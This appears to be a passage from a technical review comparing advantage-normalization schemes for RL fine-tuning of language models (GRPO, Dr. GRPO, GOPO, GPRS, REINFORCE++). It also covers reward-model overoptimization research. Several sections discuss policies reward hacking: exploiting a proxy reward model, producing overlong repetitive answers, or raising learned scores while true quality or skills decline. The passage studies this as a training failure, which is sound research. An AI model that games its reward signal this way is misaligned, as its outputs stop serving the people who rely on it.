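On the harder problems, the lead over training without scaling reached about 7 points after 300 steps and then narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a different problem set could already solve 68 percent of it before training. The model reached 85.9 percent with the division and 86.1 percent without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

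These tests used right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight, so the division could reweight prompts by a factor of only about 1.5. They provide little evidence about the much larger reweighting that reward models can cause. Ge and colleagues leave open the extension to training with human feedback.

Part of the argument does carry over. For any score, the matrix of second derivatives is

∇²E[r] = E[ (r − m) · M(y) ], where M(y) = ∇log π ∇log πᵀ + ∇²log π

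M(y) averages to zero over the policy's answers, so m can again be subtracted without changing the result. The same inequality as before then limits the curvature to at most √V times a factor that doesn't depend on the scores, so dividing by √V is a reasonable way to set step sizes for graded rewards too. But V includes the reward model's errors, so the step size suits the proxy score, and raising that score efficiently improves the answers only where it tracks quality.

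### Raising the variance on purpose

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, change the scores because of Razin and colleagues' result. For each group, their method finds the new scores with the greatest variance that stay within the reward model's range, keep the same probability-weighted mean, and never reverse the order of two answers. The best answers always get the maximum score, the worst get the minimum, and any in between share a single value. An algorithm can find these scores quickly once the answers are sorted.

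If the range is 0 to 4 and the policy gives the four answers equal probability, the earlier scores of 2.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.3 become 4, 4, 0 and 0. The mean stays at 2, and the variance rises from 0.25 to 4.

| Answer | Old score | New score | Old GRPO advantage | New GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 4 | +1.4 | +1 |
| B | 2.1 | 4 | +0.2 | +1 |
| C | 1.9 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| D | 1.3 | 0 | −1.4 | −1 |

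GRPO's usual division removes the added scale, so only the new spacing affects training. The difference between A and B disappears. B and C are now as far apart as the range allows, although the Bradley-Terry model gives only a 55 percent preference between them. The method in effect turns the reward model into a pass-or-fail test, with the cutoff where the order of the answers is least certain. Yang and colleagues report considerably faster training than with ordinary GRPO, and they see their result as an indirect explanation for the success of rule-based rewards in *DeepSeek-R1*. But the method can't add information about quality, and an error that puts two middling answers in the wrong order now does much more harm.

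### Removing the division with graded rewards

Li and colleagues compared training with and without the division, using a reward model trained on preferences, and found that removing the division worked better. Two 2026 experiments used graded rewards from other sources.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained models on writing, instruction-following and decision-support prompts. A general-purpose language model graded each answer against a rubric written for the prompt and also gave it an overall score, while programs checked explicit requirements such as length. The reward was therefore partly a model's judgment and partly computed, with no separately trained reward model. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the advantage was

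Aᵢ = 6 · (rᵢ − mean of the group)

Multiplying each score's difference from the group mean by six gives the same advantages as GRPO when the group standard deviation is one sixth. With this fixed multiplier, the best answer gets an advantage of 0.3 when the scores are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and 3 when they are 0, 0.5 and 1. GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.22 in both cases.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter policy, training with and without the division looked similar at first. The version without it then improved faster, both on the training reward and on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and reached a higher peak. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the division enlarging minor differences between near-ties. The result is consistent with that explanation but fairly weak evidence for it, because they present the test as a diagnostic, show only smoothed curves, and used a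 different judge from the one in their main experiments.

The other experiment is more informative because its scores contain no judging errors. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search the news and report probabilities for future events. They computed the reward from what happened, using the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome (1 for what occurred, 0 for everything else). Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest score on average by reporting its honest probabilities.

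The division can break this property. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and a group contains reports of 75, 80 and 85 percent. If the event happens, the 85 percent report beats the 75 percent report by 0.08. If it doesn't, the 85 percent report loses by 0.32. The expected difference is

0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.32 = 0

so the policy has no reason to move away from 80 percent. All the reports in a group face the same outcome, however, and GRPO divides by whichever spread that outcome produced. The gap in advantages between the two reports becomes about 2.4 either way. The higher report now wins 80 percent of the time and loses by the same amount 20 percent of the time, so training pushes the probability upward.

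For large groups, Ye and colleagues prove that the division shifts the target for each outcome k from its true probability q(k) to one proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where σₖ is the spread of the scores when outcome k occurs and ε is the small constant in the denominator. In the example, the spread is four times larger when the event fails to happen, so the target for "yes" rises from 80 to about 94 percent. If the reports then cluster around 94 percent, the same calculation gives a target of about 98 percent. With more than two outcomes, the shift can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes.

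The measured effect was overconfidence. The table shows the results after 39 training steps, when the untrained model's Brier score was 0.731.

| Score used as the reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Invalid forecasts with division | Invalid forecasts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

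Invalid forecasts receive the worst possible Brier score, 2, and account for about half of the gap in the first row. The second row is a better comparison because both runs had a similar number of invalid forecasts, and the gap there is 0.092. With either reward, training with the division made the model's probabilities worse than they were before training. The share of valid forecasts whose most likely outcome was correct did not differ significantly. The statistical tests account for variation between questions but not between repeated training runs.

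Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do harm even when every score is exact, because it discards the size of the gaps between scores, which may show how much better one answer is than another.

### Telling a flat signal from noise

A small spread in scores still carries real signal if the scoring errors are even smaller. This holds for the forecasting reward and for Razin and colleagues' squeezed version of ArmoRM, which was designed to rank answers in the same order as the gold score. Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense for the squeezed scores because the gaps between them were shrunk arbitrarily, but in forecasting the size of the gaps mattered.

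A small spread in scores is mostly noise when the answers hardly differ in quality and the reward model responds to differences in wording. This becomes more likely as training makes the answers more alike. Weng and colleagues expected their judge's overall score to become less useful for separating a prompt's answers, so they reduced its weight to zero over 800 steps and relied increasingly on the rubric and the programmed checks.

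The group's scores alone don't show whether their spread comes from differences in answer quality or from reward-model error. Scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 could come from an exact scorer and three answers of slightly different quality, or from a reward model with a typical error of 0.04 and three equally good answers. Any formula that uses only these scores, with or without the division, gives the same advantages in both cases. A larger group gives a better estimate of the total variance, V = s² + n², but not of how much of it comes from quality (s²) and how much from error (n²).

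A second, independent scoring of the same answers can separate them. If the errors in the two scorings are unrelated to each other and to quality, the covariance between the first and second scores estimates s², and the rest of V is n². Weng and colleagues scored the same 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. With the language model's judgments alone, the sign of an answer's advantage changed between scorings 18.6 percent of the time. Adding the programmed checks reduced this to 11.8 percent. They had chosen prompts on which the answers differed in meeting explicit requirements, so the improvement may be smaller on other prompts.

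Repeated scoring works for a judge whose scores vary between runs. With a deterministic reward model, the second score would have to come from another model, preferably one trained on different preference data. Even then, a bias that both models share, such as a preference for long answers, would count as quality.

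## Using ranks, within-group wins or batch-wide scaling instead

Reward models learn from comparisons, so several research groups have proposed using their scores only to compare answers. Ranking methods keep the order of the scores in a group and discard the gaps between them. Batch-wide scaling keeps the gaps and measures them against the spread of the whole training batch. Neither approach can separate an answer's quality from the reward model's error, but the choice affects which errors influence the policy most.

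### What GRPO optimizes in groups of two

In groups of two, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, so it already discards the gap. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive what this kind of training maximizes. An answer's expected advantage is

P(it outscores a random answer from the policy) − P(the random answer outscores it)

which is a win rate stretched to run from −1 to +1. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that treats training as a two-player game, uses essentially the same quantity as its payoff.

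Vojnovic and Yun also find the policies at which training comes to rest. If clipping plays no part, every answer that such a policy still produces satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, a(y) is the answer's expected advantage and β is the KL coefficient. The more usual objective, expected score minus a KL penalty, leads to a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). That exponential depends on the size of the score, but in groups of two a(y) depends only on how often the answer wins.

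Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives the higher-scoring one a 10 percent chance, and β is 0.04. Under the usual objective, a score gap of 0.1 raises that chance to 58 percent, and a gap of 0.01 raises it to only 12.5 percent. GRPO with groups of two raises it to 96 percent in both cases, although a gap of 0.01 implies that annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer only 50.25 percent of the time. If the reward model scores the worse answer higher, the policy ends up giving that answer 96 percent of the time.

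Random scoring errors would weaken this effect. In the earlier noisy-pair example, the better answer scored higher 59 percent of the time, and with that win rate the policy would settle at about 81 percent. But a deterministic reward model repeats the same mistake in every group, so the mistake doesn't average out.

In very large groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter again if there are more than two possible answers. The objective becomes the expected score divided by σ, the standard deviation of the current policy's scores. This is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient β by σ, so the penalty's effective weight is βσ. When the policy concentrates on a few answers, σ falls and the penalty weakens, often after the policy has already moved far from the reference model. Dr. GRPO doesn't weaken the penalty in this way because it only subtracts the mean.

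### GOPO and evenly spaced ranks

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, which Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) introduce in *GOPO*, uses only the order of the scores in groups of any size. The trainer sorts the answers by reward-model score, gives the best an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them:

Aᵢ = 2 − 4(ρᵢ − 1)/(G − 1)

where ρᵢ is the answer's rank, starting at 1 for the best. In a group of eight, neighboring answers are 0.57 apart. Everything else in GRPO stays the same.

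GOPO's advantages depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay the same even if, for example, the reward model squeezes the differences among good answers more than those among bad ones. GRPO's division corrects only for uniform stretching or squeezing.

Choi and colleagues argue that preference training makes a reward model good at telling which answer is better but poor at telling by how much. Its judgment of which answer is better is least reliable for near-ties. In a group with scores of 2.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.3, the gap between the top two answers implies a 65 percent chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred, and the gap between the middle two implies a 55 percent chance. GRPO's advantages differ by 1.2 for the top pair and 0.4 for the middle pair, while GOPO's differ by 1.33 for both. GRPO enlarges near-ties when all the scores in a group are close, but GOPO also enlarges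 them when other scores in the group are clearly different. Choi and colleagues describe this as amplifying "small but reliable" differences, but ranks can't be used to distinguish reliable differences from unreliable ones. *HumorGen* (2026), a study of training models to write humor, kept ordinary normalization at first because ranks discard information about the strength of preferences.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 128 prompts per step with eight answers to each. A Skywork reward model scored the answers, except in the smallest model's chat run, which used a reward model called QRM. GPT-5 then compared answers from GOPO and GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps, using five criteria and a majority vote. The table gives GOPO's win rates over all the tested checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

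| Policy size | Summaries, average | Summaries, range | Chat, average | Chat, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 51–62% | 51% | 47–57% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 46–60% | 53% | 47–60% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 52–61% | 53% | 46–59% |

GOPO has a small lead on summaries and a smaller one on chat. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, GOPO's win rate on summaries averaged 57 percent over the first three checkpoints and 50 percent over the last three, which suggests that ranks sped up training without improving the final result.

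Choi and colleagues report that GOPO reached GRPO's best validation score in about half the steps. With the largest policy, it took 100 of 200 steps on summaries and 125 on chat, and GPT-5 preferred the answers from those early checkpoints to the final GRPO policy's answers 52 and 53 percent of the time, respectively. The validation score comes from the same reward model as the training score, so by itself it shows only how quickly the policy raises the proxy score. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the smallest policy also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO.

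### How much of the lead comes from larger updates

GOPO's advantages are typically larger than GRPO's. The squared advantages in a GRPO group average 1, and those in a GOPO group average

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

The ratio is 2.22 for a group of four answers, 1.71 for eight, and close to 1.33 for very large groups. Choi and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance grows by the same factor, assuming that, given the advantages, the answers' gradients are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the software divides by G − 1 when computing GRPO's standard deviation, the ratio for eight answers rises to 1.96.

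The increase comes from using +2 and −2 as endpoints. *HumorGen* tested ranks spread from −1 to +1, which had a standard deviation of 0.60, well below GRPO's 1.

A variance ratio of 1.71 means that advantages are typically about 1.31 times as large. AdamW mostly cancels a constant factor that scales the whole gradient, but this factor scales only the advantages and not the KL penalty. Multiplying every advantage by 1.31 while keeping β fixed therefore has nearly the same effect as dividing β by 1.31. GOPO effectively trains with a weaker KL penalty, even when both methods use the same β.

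The KL divergence rose faster under GOPO, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its larger gradients. They used a KL limit to decide when to stop training the two larger models, but they compared GOPO with GRPO at equal numbers of training steps, by which point the GOPO policy had moved further from the reference model. Larger updates could therefore partly explain why GOPO had a higher win rate and needed fewer steps. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would show more clearly how much ranking contributes.

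Another solution is to normalize the ranks. *RankBuffer* (2026) ranks answers to open-ended prompts against stored earlier answers. It maps the ranks to evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1, then applies GRPO's usual formula. Apart from the effect of a small reward for correct formatting, the resulting advantages have the same total size as GRPO's. For a group of eight, the same normalization would reduce GOPO's top advantage from 2 to about 1.53.

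*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) tested GOPO independently on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Each group had eight answers, scored by a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 37.1 percent with ranks and 36.4 percent with GRPO's normalization of the same scores. Ranks did better on six benchmarks and worse by 4 points on the seventh, but each result comes from a single training run, so the small overall difference could easily be chance.

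Pronesti and colleagues also point out that bounded advantages don't make updates less noisy. Their own method, which combines a verifier with the process reward model, gives tied answers the average of their ranks. GOPO's formula has no rule for ties, so two copies of the same answer can receive different advantages.

### GPRS and the share of the group an answer beats

Group Preference Reward Shaping (GPRS) counts wins. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, replace each score with the share of the group that the answer matches or beats, including itself:

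Bᵢ = (number of answers in the group scoring no higher than answer i) / G

They then subtract the group mean of B without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of four without ties, the shares are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the advantages are 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375.

This turns out to be GOPO on a smaller scale. If an answer beats a share w of the *other* answers, and there are no ties, then

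GOPO advantage = 4(w − ½)

GPRS advantage = (1 − 1/G)(w − ½)

The two methods order and space the answers identically, but in a group of four GOPO's advantages are 5.3 times as large.

In a group without ties, the shares always have the same average, however good the answers are. For four answers, that average is 0.625. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that within-group win rates add up to a constant, so no change in the policy can raise the group's average reward, although training still updates the policy at full strength. Someone training with GPRS therefore can't track progress by the average of B and needs the original scores or an outside evaluation.

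Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and no KL penalty toward the reference model, one update produces a policy whose answers beat the old policy's at least half the time. The reward model's scores determine which answer wins, so a win counts even when human readers would prefer the other answer.

In the experiments, GPRS, GRPO and REINFORCE++ (a method with batch-wide scaling) each used four answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

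| Win rate over the starting model | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | GPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 8B | 52.5% | 51.1% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 57.6% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Dialogue, Llama 8B | 55.1% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 56.0% | 55.5% | 64.3% |

GPRS came first in every row, although it led REINFORCE++ by less than one point in two of them. Zhu and colleagues then trained the Pythia policy with reward models of 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Results varied considerably with reward model size under GRPO and REINFORCE++, but much less under GPRS.

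In the Llama dialogue runs, GRPO and REINFORCE++ raised the reward-model scores but produced excessively long and often repetitive answers. GPRS also raised the scores, and its training remained stable. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPRS's use of comparisons, but the scale of the advantages could also explain it. In groups of four, a GPRS advantage is typically 0.28, compared with 1 for GRPO, and all the methods used β = 0.05. The KL penalty was therefore about 3.6 times as strong relative to the reward for GPRS as for GRPO. A GRPO run with β near 0.18 would show whether a stronger penalty alone could prevent the long answers.

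GOPO's results partly support this explanation. GOPO uses the same ranks with a weaker effective penalty, and its reward-model scores and KL divergence rose faster than GRPO's. If ranking alone restrained the policy, it should have restrained GOPO's policy somewhat too.

The GRPO baseline in the GPRS experiments may also have been poor. The GRPO-trained Llama answered a question about the best time to visit Hawaii by describing how a shop's card-payment system works. One example can't show how often this happened, but an answer so far off topic suggests a badly damaged policy, which would be easy to beat.

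### REINFORCE++ and the spread of the batch

Hu and colleagues, who proved that GRPO's advantage is biased, propose dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. In a batch of a thousand or more answers, any one answer barely affects this number, so the bias nearly disappears. Their method, REINFORCE++, has two variants.

The basic variant needs only one answer per prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the batch) / (standard deviation of the batch)

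It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, as PPO does. Hu and colleagues recommend this variant for general preference training because a batch of 1,024 answers can then cover 1,024 different prompts.

The variant with a group baseline samples several answers per prompt and subtracts their mean first:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of these differences over the batch)

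This is Dr. GRPO's advantage divided by one number for the whole batch. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, as in GRPO, but its estimator is half the squared log-ratio of the policy's and reference model's probabilities. When the samples come from the current policy, this estimator's gradient matches that of the divergence from the policy to the reference model. The gradient of GRPO's estimator instead matches that of the divergence from the reference model to the policy, as Vojnovic and Yun also found. It can become very large when the policy gives an answer far less probability than the reference model does.

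The basic variant loses one benefit of group-relative training. Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's scores with an arbitrary offset, which the group mean removes but the batch mean doesn't. A high enough offset gives every answer to a prompt a positive advantage, even the bad ones. The offsets don't bias the average update, but they add noise. They also increase the batch's standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the real differences between answers.

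### The same four scores under every scheme

The table applies each method to the scores 2.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.3. For REINFORCE++, the assumed batch has a mean and standard deviation of 1. The differences from the group means have an assumed standard deviation of 0.7. The table omits the KL penalty.

| Answer | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | GOPO | GPRS | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++ with group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
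| A (2.7) | +0.7 | +1.4 | +2 | +0.375 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| B (2.1) | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.67 | +0.125 | +1.1 | +0.14 |
| C (1.9) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.67 | −0.125 | +0.9 | −0.14 |
| D (1.3) | −0.7 | −1.4 | −2 | −0.375 | +0.3 | −1.0 |

Basic REINFORCE++ reinforces all four answers because they all score above the batch average. The other methods reinforce the same answers as each other but separate B from C by different amounts. With GOPO and GPRS, the gap between B and C is a third of the gap between A and D, compared with a seventh for the methods that keep the spacing of the scores.

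The methods differ further when the scores change. The next table gives the advantage of A, the best answer, when all the gaps between scores shrink to a tenth of their size and, separately, when D gets the mistaken score of 9.3 from the earlier outlier example. The batch statistics stay the same in both cases.

| | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | GOPO | GPRS | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++ with group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
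| A, gaps at a tenth | +0.07 | +1.4 | +2 | +0.375 | +1.07 | +0.1 |
| A, when D scores 9.3 | −1.3 | −0.42 | +0.67 | +0.125 | +1.7 | −1.86 |
| D, when D scores 9.3 | +5.3 | +1.72 | +2 | +0.375 | +8.3 | +7.57 |

Ranks handle the false score best. D still ranks first, but A keeps the positive advantage that it loses under GRPO, and A's lead over C doesn't change. Ranks don't help when the gaps between scores shrink, because the advantages stay at full size whether or not the differences are real.

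Batch-wide scaling with a group baseline keeps advantages small in a closely matched group. Unlike Dr. GRPO, it also adjusts to the overall scale of a new reward model. However, one absurd score can dominate the update. With groups of four and a batch of 1,024, a single outlier's advantage can approach 28, while GRPO's limit for a group of four is 1.73. Hu and colleagues describe batch normalization as robust to outliers, which is true of the batch's mean and standard deviation but not of the outlier's own advantage. Their implementation also clips rewards to a fixed range, and the clipping, rather than the normalization, would limit the effect of a score like 9.3.

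Batch-wide scaling also doesn't protect against reward variance falling on every prompt at once. The squared advantages always add up to the number of answers in the batch. If the policy's answers become more alike on every prompt, the batch's standard deviation falls, and dividing by it enlarges the remaining differences, as GRPO does within each group.

### REINFORCE++ against GRPO

Hu and colleagues tested the basic variant by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with answers averaging 832 tokens, and GRPO scored 46.8 with answers averaging 860 tokens.

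REINFORCE++ therefore ties with GRPO in quality, with answers about 3 percent shorter. Hu and colleagues emphasize the score per token, which is slightly higher for REINFORCE++ (0.0561) than for GRPO (0.0544). ReMax, an older method that compares each answer with the model's most predictable one, does equally well on that measure, at 0.0560, but its overall score is lower, at 45.1.

The same comparison includes RLOO, whose advantages differ from Dr. GRPO's only by a constant factor. RLOO scored 44.6, 2.2 points below GRPO, with slightly longer answers. Both methods used four answers per prompt. This is evidence for dividing by the group's standard deviation, even with a reward model trained on preferences. But Li and colleagues got better results without the division. Differences in the size of the updates or in the KL penalty could explain either result.

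During training, GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, while REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily with a much smaller divergence. Hu and colleagues conclude that GRPO was "hacking" the reward model. But they inferred this from the KL curve without a gold score, and a policy can move far from its reference model while genuinely improving. If GRPO's policy did exploit the reward model, its Arena-Hard score still didn't fall below that of REINFORCE++.

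It is also unclear whether batch-wide scaling caused the slower KL growth, because REINFORCE++ and GRPO differed in other ways that could each change how far the policy moves. REINFORCE++ sampled one answer per prompt, and GRPO sampled four. REINFORCE++ subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO added a separate penalty with a different estimator. The two methods also used different baselines.

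When Zhu and colleagues gave REINFORCE++ and GRPO the same number of answers per prompt, REINFORCE++ beat GRPO by 8 to 10 points in two of the four settings and trailed slightly in the other two. It also produced excessively long answers in the Llama dialogue run, as GRPO did, so batch-wide scaling doesn't reliably prevent that form of reward hacking.

The variant with a group baseline would make a cleaner comparison with GRPO, but Hu and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems with Python tools and checkable answers. It averaged 24.1 percent over five competition benchmarks, compared with 22.6 percent for GRPO. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, also found a clear benefit from combining the group's mean with the batch's standard deviation. But *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found no significant difference in performance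 or in the growth of answer length between normalizing over each group, normalizing over part of a batch and not normalizing. Like the GSM8K tests, these comparisons used checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about reward models.

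## Rising reward-model scores with falling quality

Hu and colleagues had only KL curves to suggest that GRPO was exploiting its reward model. Detecting overoptimization requires a separate score that isn't used in training.

### The gold-score experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges, because human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. They called this model's score the gold score. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on the score from one of these smaller models, the proxy score, and used the gold model only to measure the result.

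The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

where α_RL and β_RL are fitted constants (β_RL is unrelated to the KL coefficient β). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1). If x is the distance as a fraction of d*, the gain as a fraction of its peak is x(1 − log x), whatever the two constants are.

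| KL divergence, relative to the peak | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score, relative to the peak | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

Stopping at a quarter of the best divergence loses 15 percent of the gain, and continuing to four times the best divergence loses 39 percent. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore stop early. The formula fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

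Larger reward models had a smaller β_RL and about the same α_RL, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger divergence. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random scoring errors can't explain the fall in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s and n as before, expected quality rises by s²/(s² + n²) for every point of proxy score. With n = 0.3, the rise is 0.92 when s = 1 and 0.10 when s = 0.1. It can be very small but never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward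 model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The gold score is itself a reward model's output, so the method can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimizers. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, reached its peak gold score at a much smaller divergence than PPO. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score. A larger divergence under GRPO than under another algorithm is therefore not evidence of more overoptimization.

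### How the safe distance depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by at most

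s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms inside the minimum have separate causes. A divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they hold no information about any others.

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further exposes it to the reward model's errors without raising the guaranteed gain. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by 37 percent.

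To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that each reward model could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, a line in log M explained 99.0 percent, and a line in √M explained 80.3 percent. The data clearly show steeply diminishing returns, but the exact form is less certain.

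Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. Their strongest selection, the best of 8,192, corresponds to about 8 nats, whereas PPO runs can reach hundreds. The logarithmic rule may well hold for GRPO, but the number of nats that is safe for best-of-n is weak evidence of how many are safe for GRPO.

For very small movements, a forecast is possible before training starts. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that ideal reweighting toward high proxy scores changes human-rated quality by approximately

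A · √KL + B · KL, with A = √2 · ρ · s

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy score and human-rated quality, and s is the standard deviation of that quality. B is negative when the gain is starting to level off. Both constants can come from several people's ratings of the same few hundred answers. The forecast is meant for divergences up to 0.1 and can't locate the later peak. In a real training run on preference pairs, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting gives at the same divergence.

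### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If a reward model fails on answers unlike its training data, an obvious remedy is to label the current policy's answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Splitting a distance d into k equal moves, each with a fresh reward model, gives

k · (d/k) · ( α_RL − β_RL · log(d/k) ) = R(d) + β_RL · d · log k

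If distances add up across rounds and both constants stay the same, a policy that stops at d* would gain 2.4 times as much from four rounds as from one.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score. Each round collected new preferences on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and gold scores remained.

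Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage must come from the amount of data, because the pooled dataset was four times as large by the fourth round. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did far better than the first-round model, so newer data helps too. Averaging the reward models from all the rounds added little benefit at this size.

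Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the damage from overoptimization carried over, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

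The formula divides one distance into short moves, but Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough to pass the peak in quality before they introduced the next reward model, so their experiment doesn't directly test the predicted gain. Their results suggest that the reward model should be retrained before quality starts to fall, because a new one doesn't reliably repair an overoptimized policy.

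### DeepSeek-R1's preference-reward stage

None of these experiments used GRPO. The best-known evidence from GRPO comes from the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, which lasted 1,700 steps and used both reasoning problems and general requests.

DeepSeek used two reward models to score responses to general requests. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs, keeping the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths across the dataset to discourage a preference for long ones. This model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe." This model scored each answer separately rather than in pairs, and its score also covered the reasoning, since harmful content can appear there.

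DeepSeek scored answers to general prompts with either the helpfulness or the safety reward model, depending on which set the prompt belonged to, and added a reward for correct formatting. Reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards. Because the model tended to mix languages, another reward measured the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 1 to 0.7 after higher settings produced incoherent text.

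*DeepSeek-R1* reports adding general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 training steps, because longer training on these rewards may lead to reward hacking. As evidence, its supplement includes one figure showing that the reward rose during training with the helpfulness model while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

The figure shows that a policy trained with GRPO can raise a learned helpfulness score while losing an ability its developers care about, and that the loss did not show in the reward curve. This happened in a large developer's own training. The developer had built the reward model on the same architecture as the policy and had taken precautions against length bias.

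But Codeforces measures programming ability, so it isn't a gold score for helpfulness. The helpfulness model was trained on non-reasoning questions, so there was no reason to expect its scores to track programming ability. Answers to ordinary requests may have improved while the policy lost some of its skill at long reasoning. That would mean the two goals conflicted, not that the helpfulness model misjudged the kind of answers it was trained on. Telling these explanations apart would require human ratings of the general answers at several points in training.

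The figure also can't show what caused the decline, because it includes no comparison runs that use PPO, omit division by the standard deviation, or apply a stronger KL penalty. The released model still outperformed 96.3 percent of human participants on Codeforces, so it remained strong at programming after 400 steps of preference rewards. That result doesn't show how much was lost in those steps.

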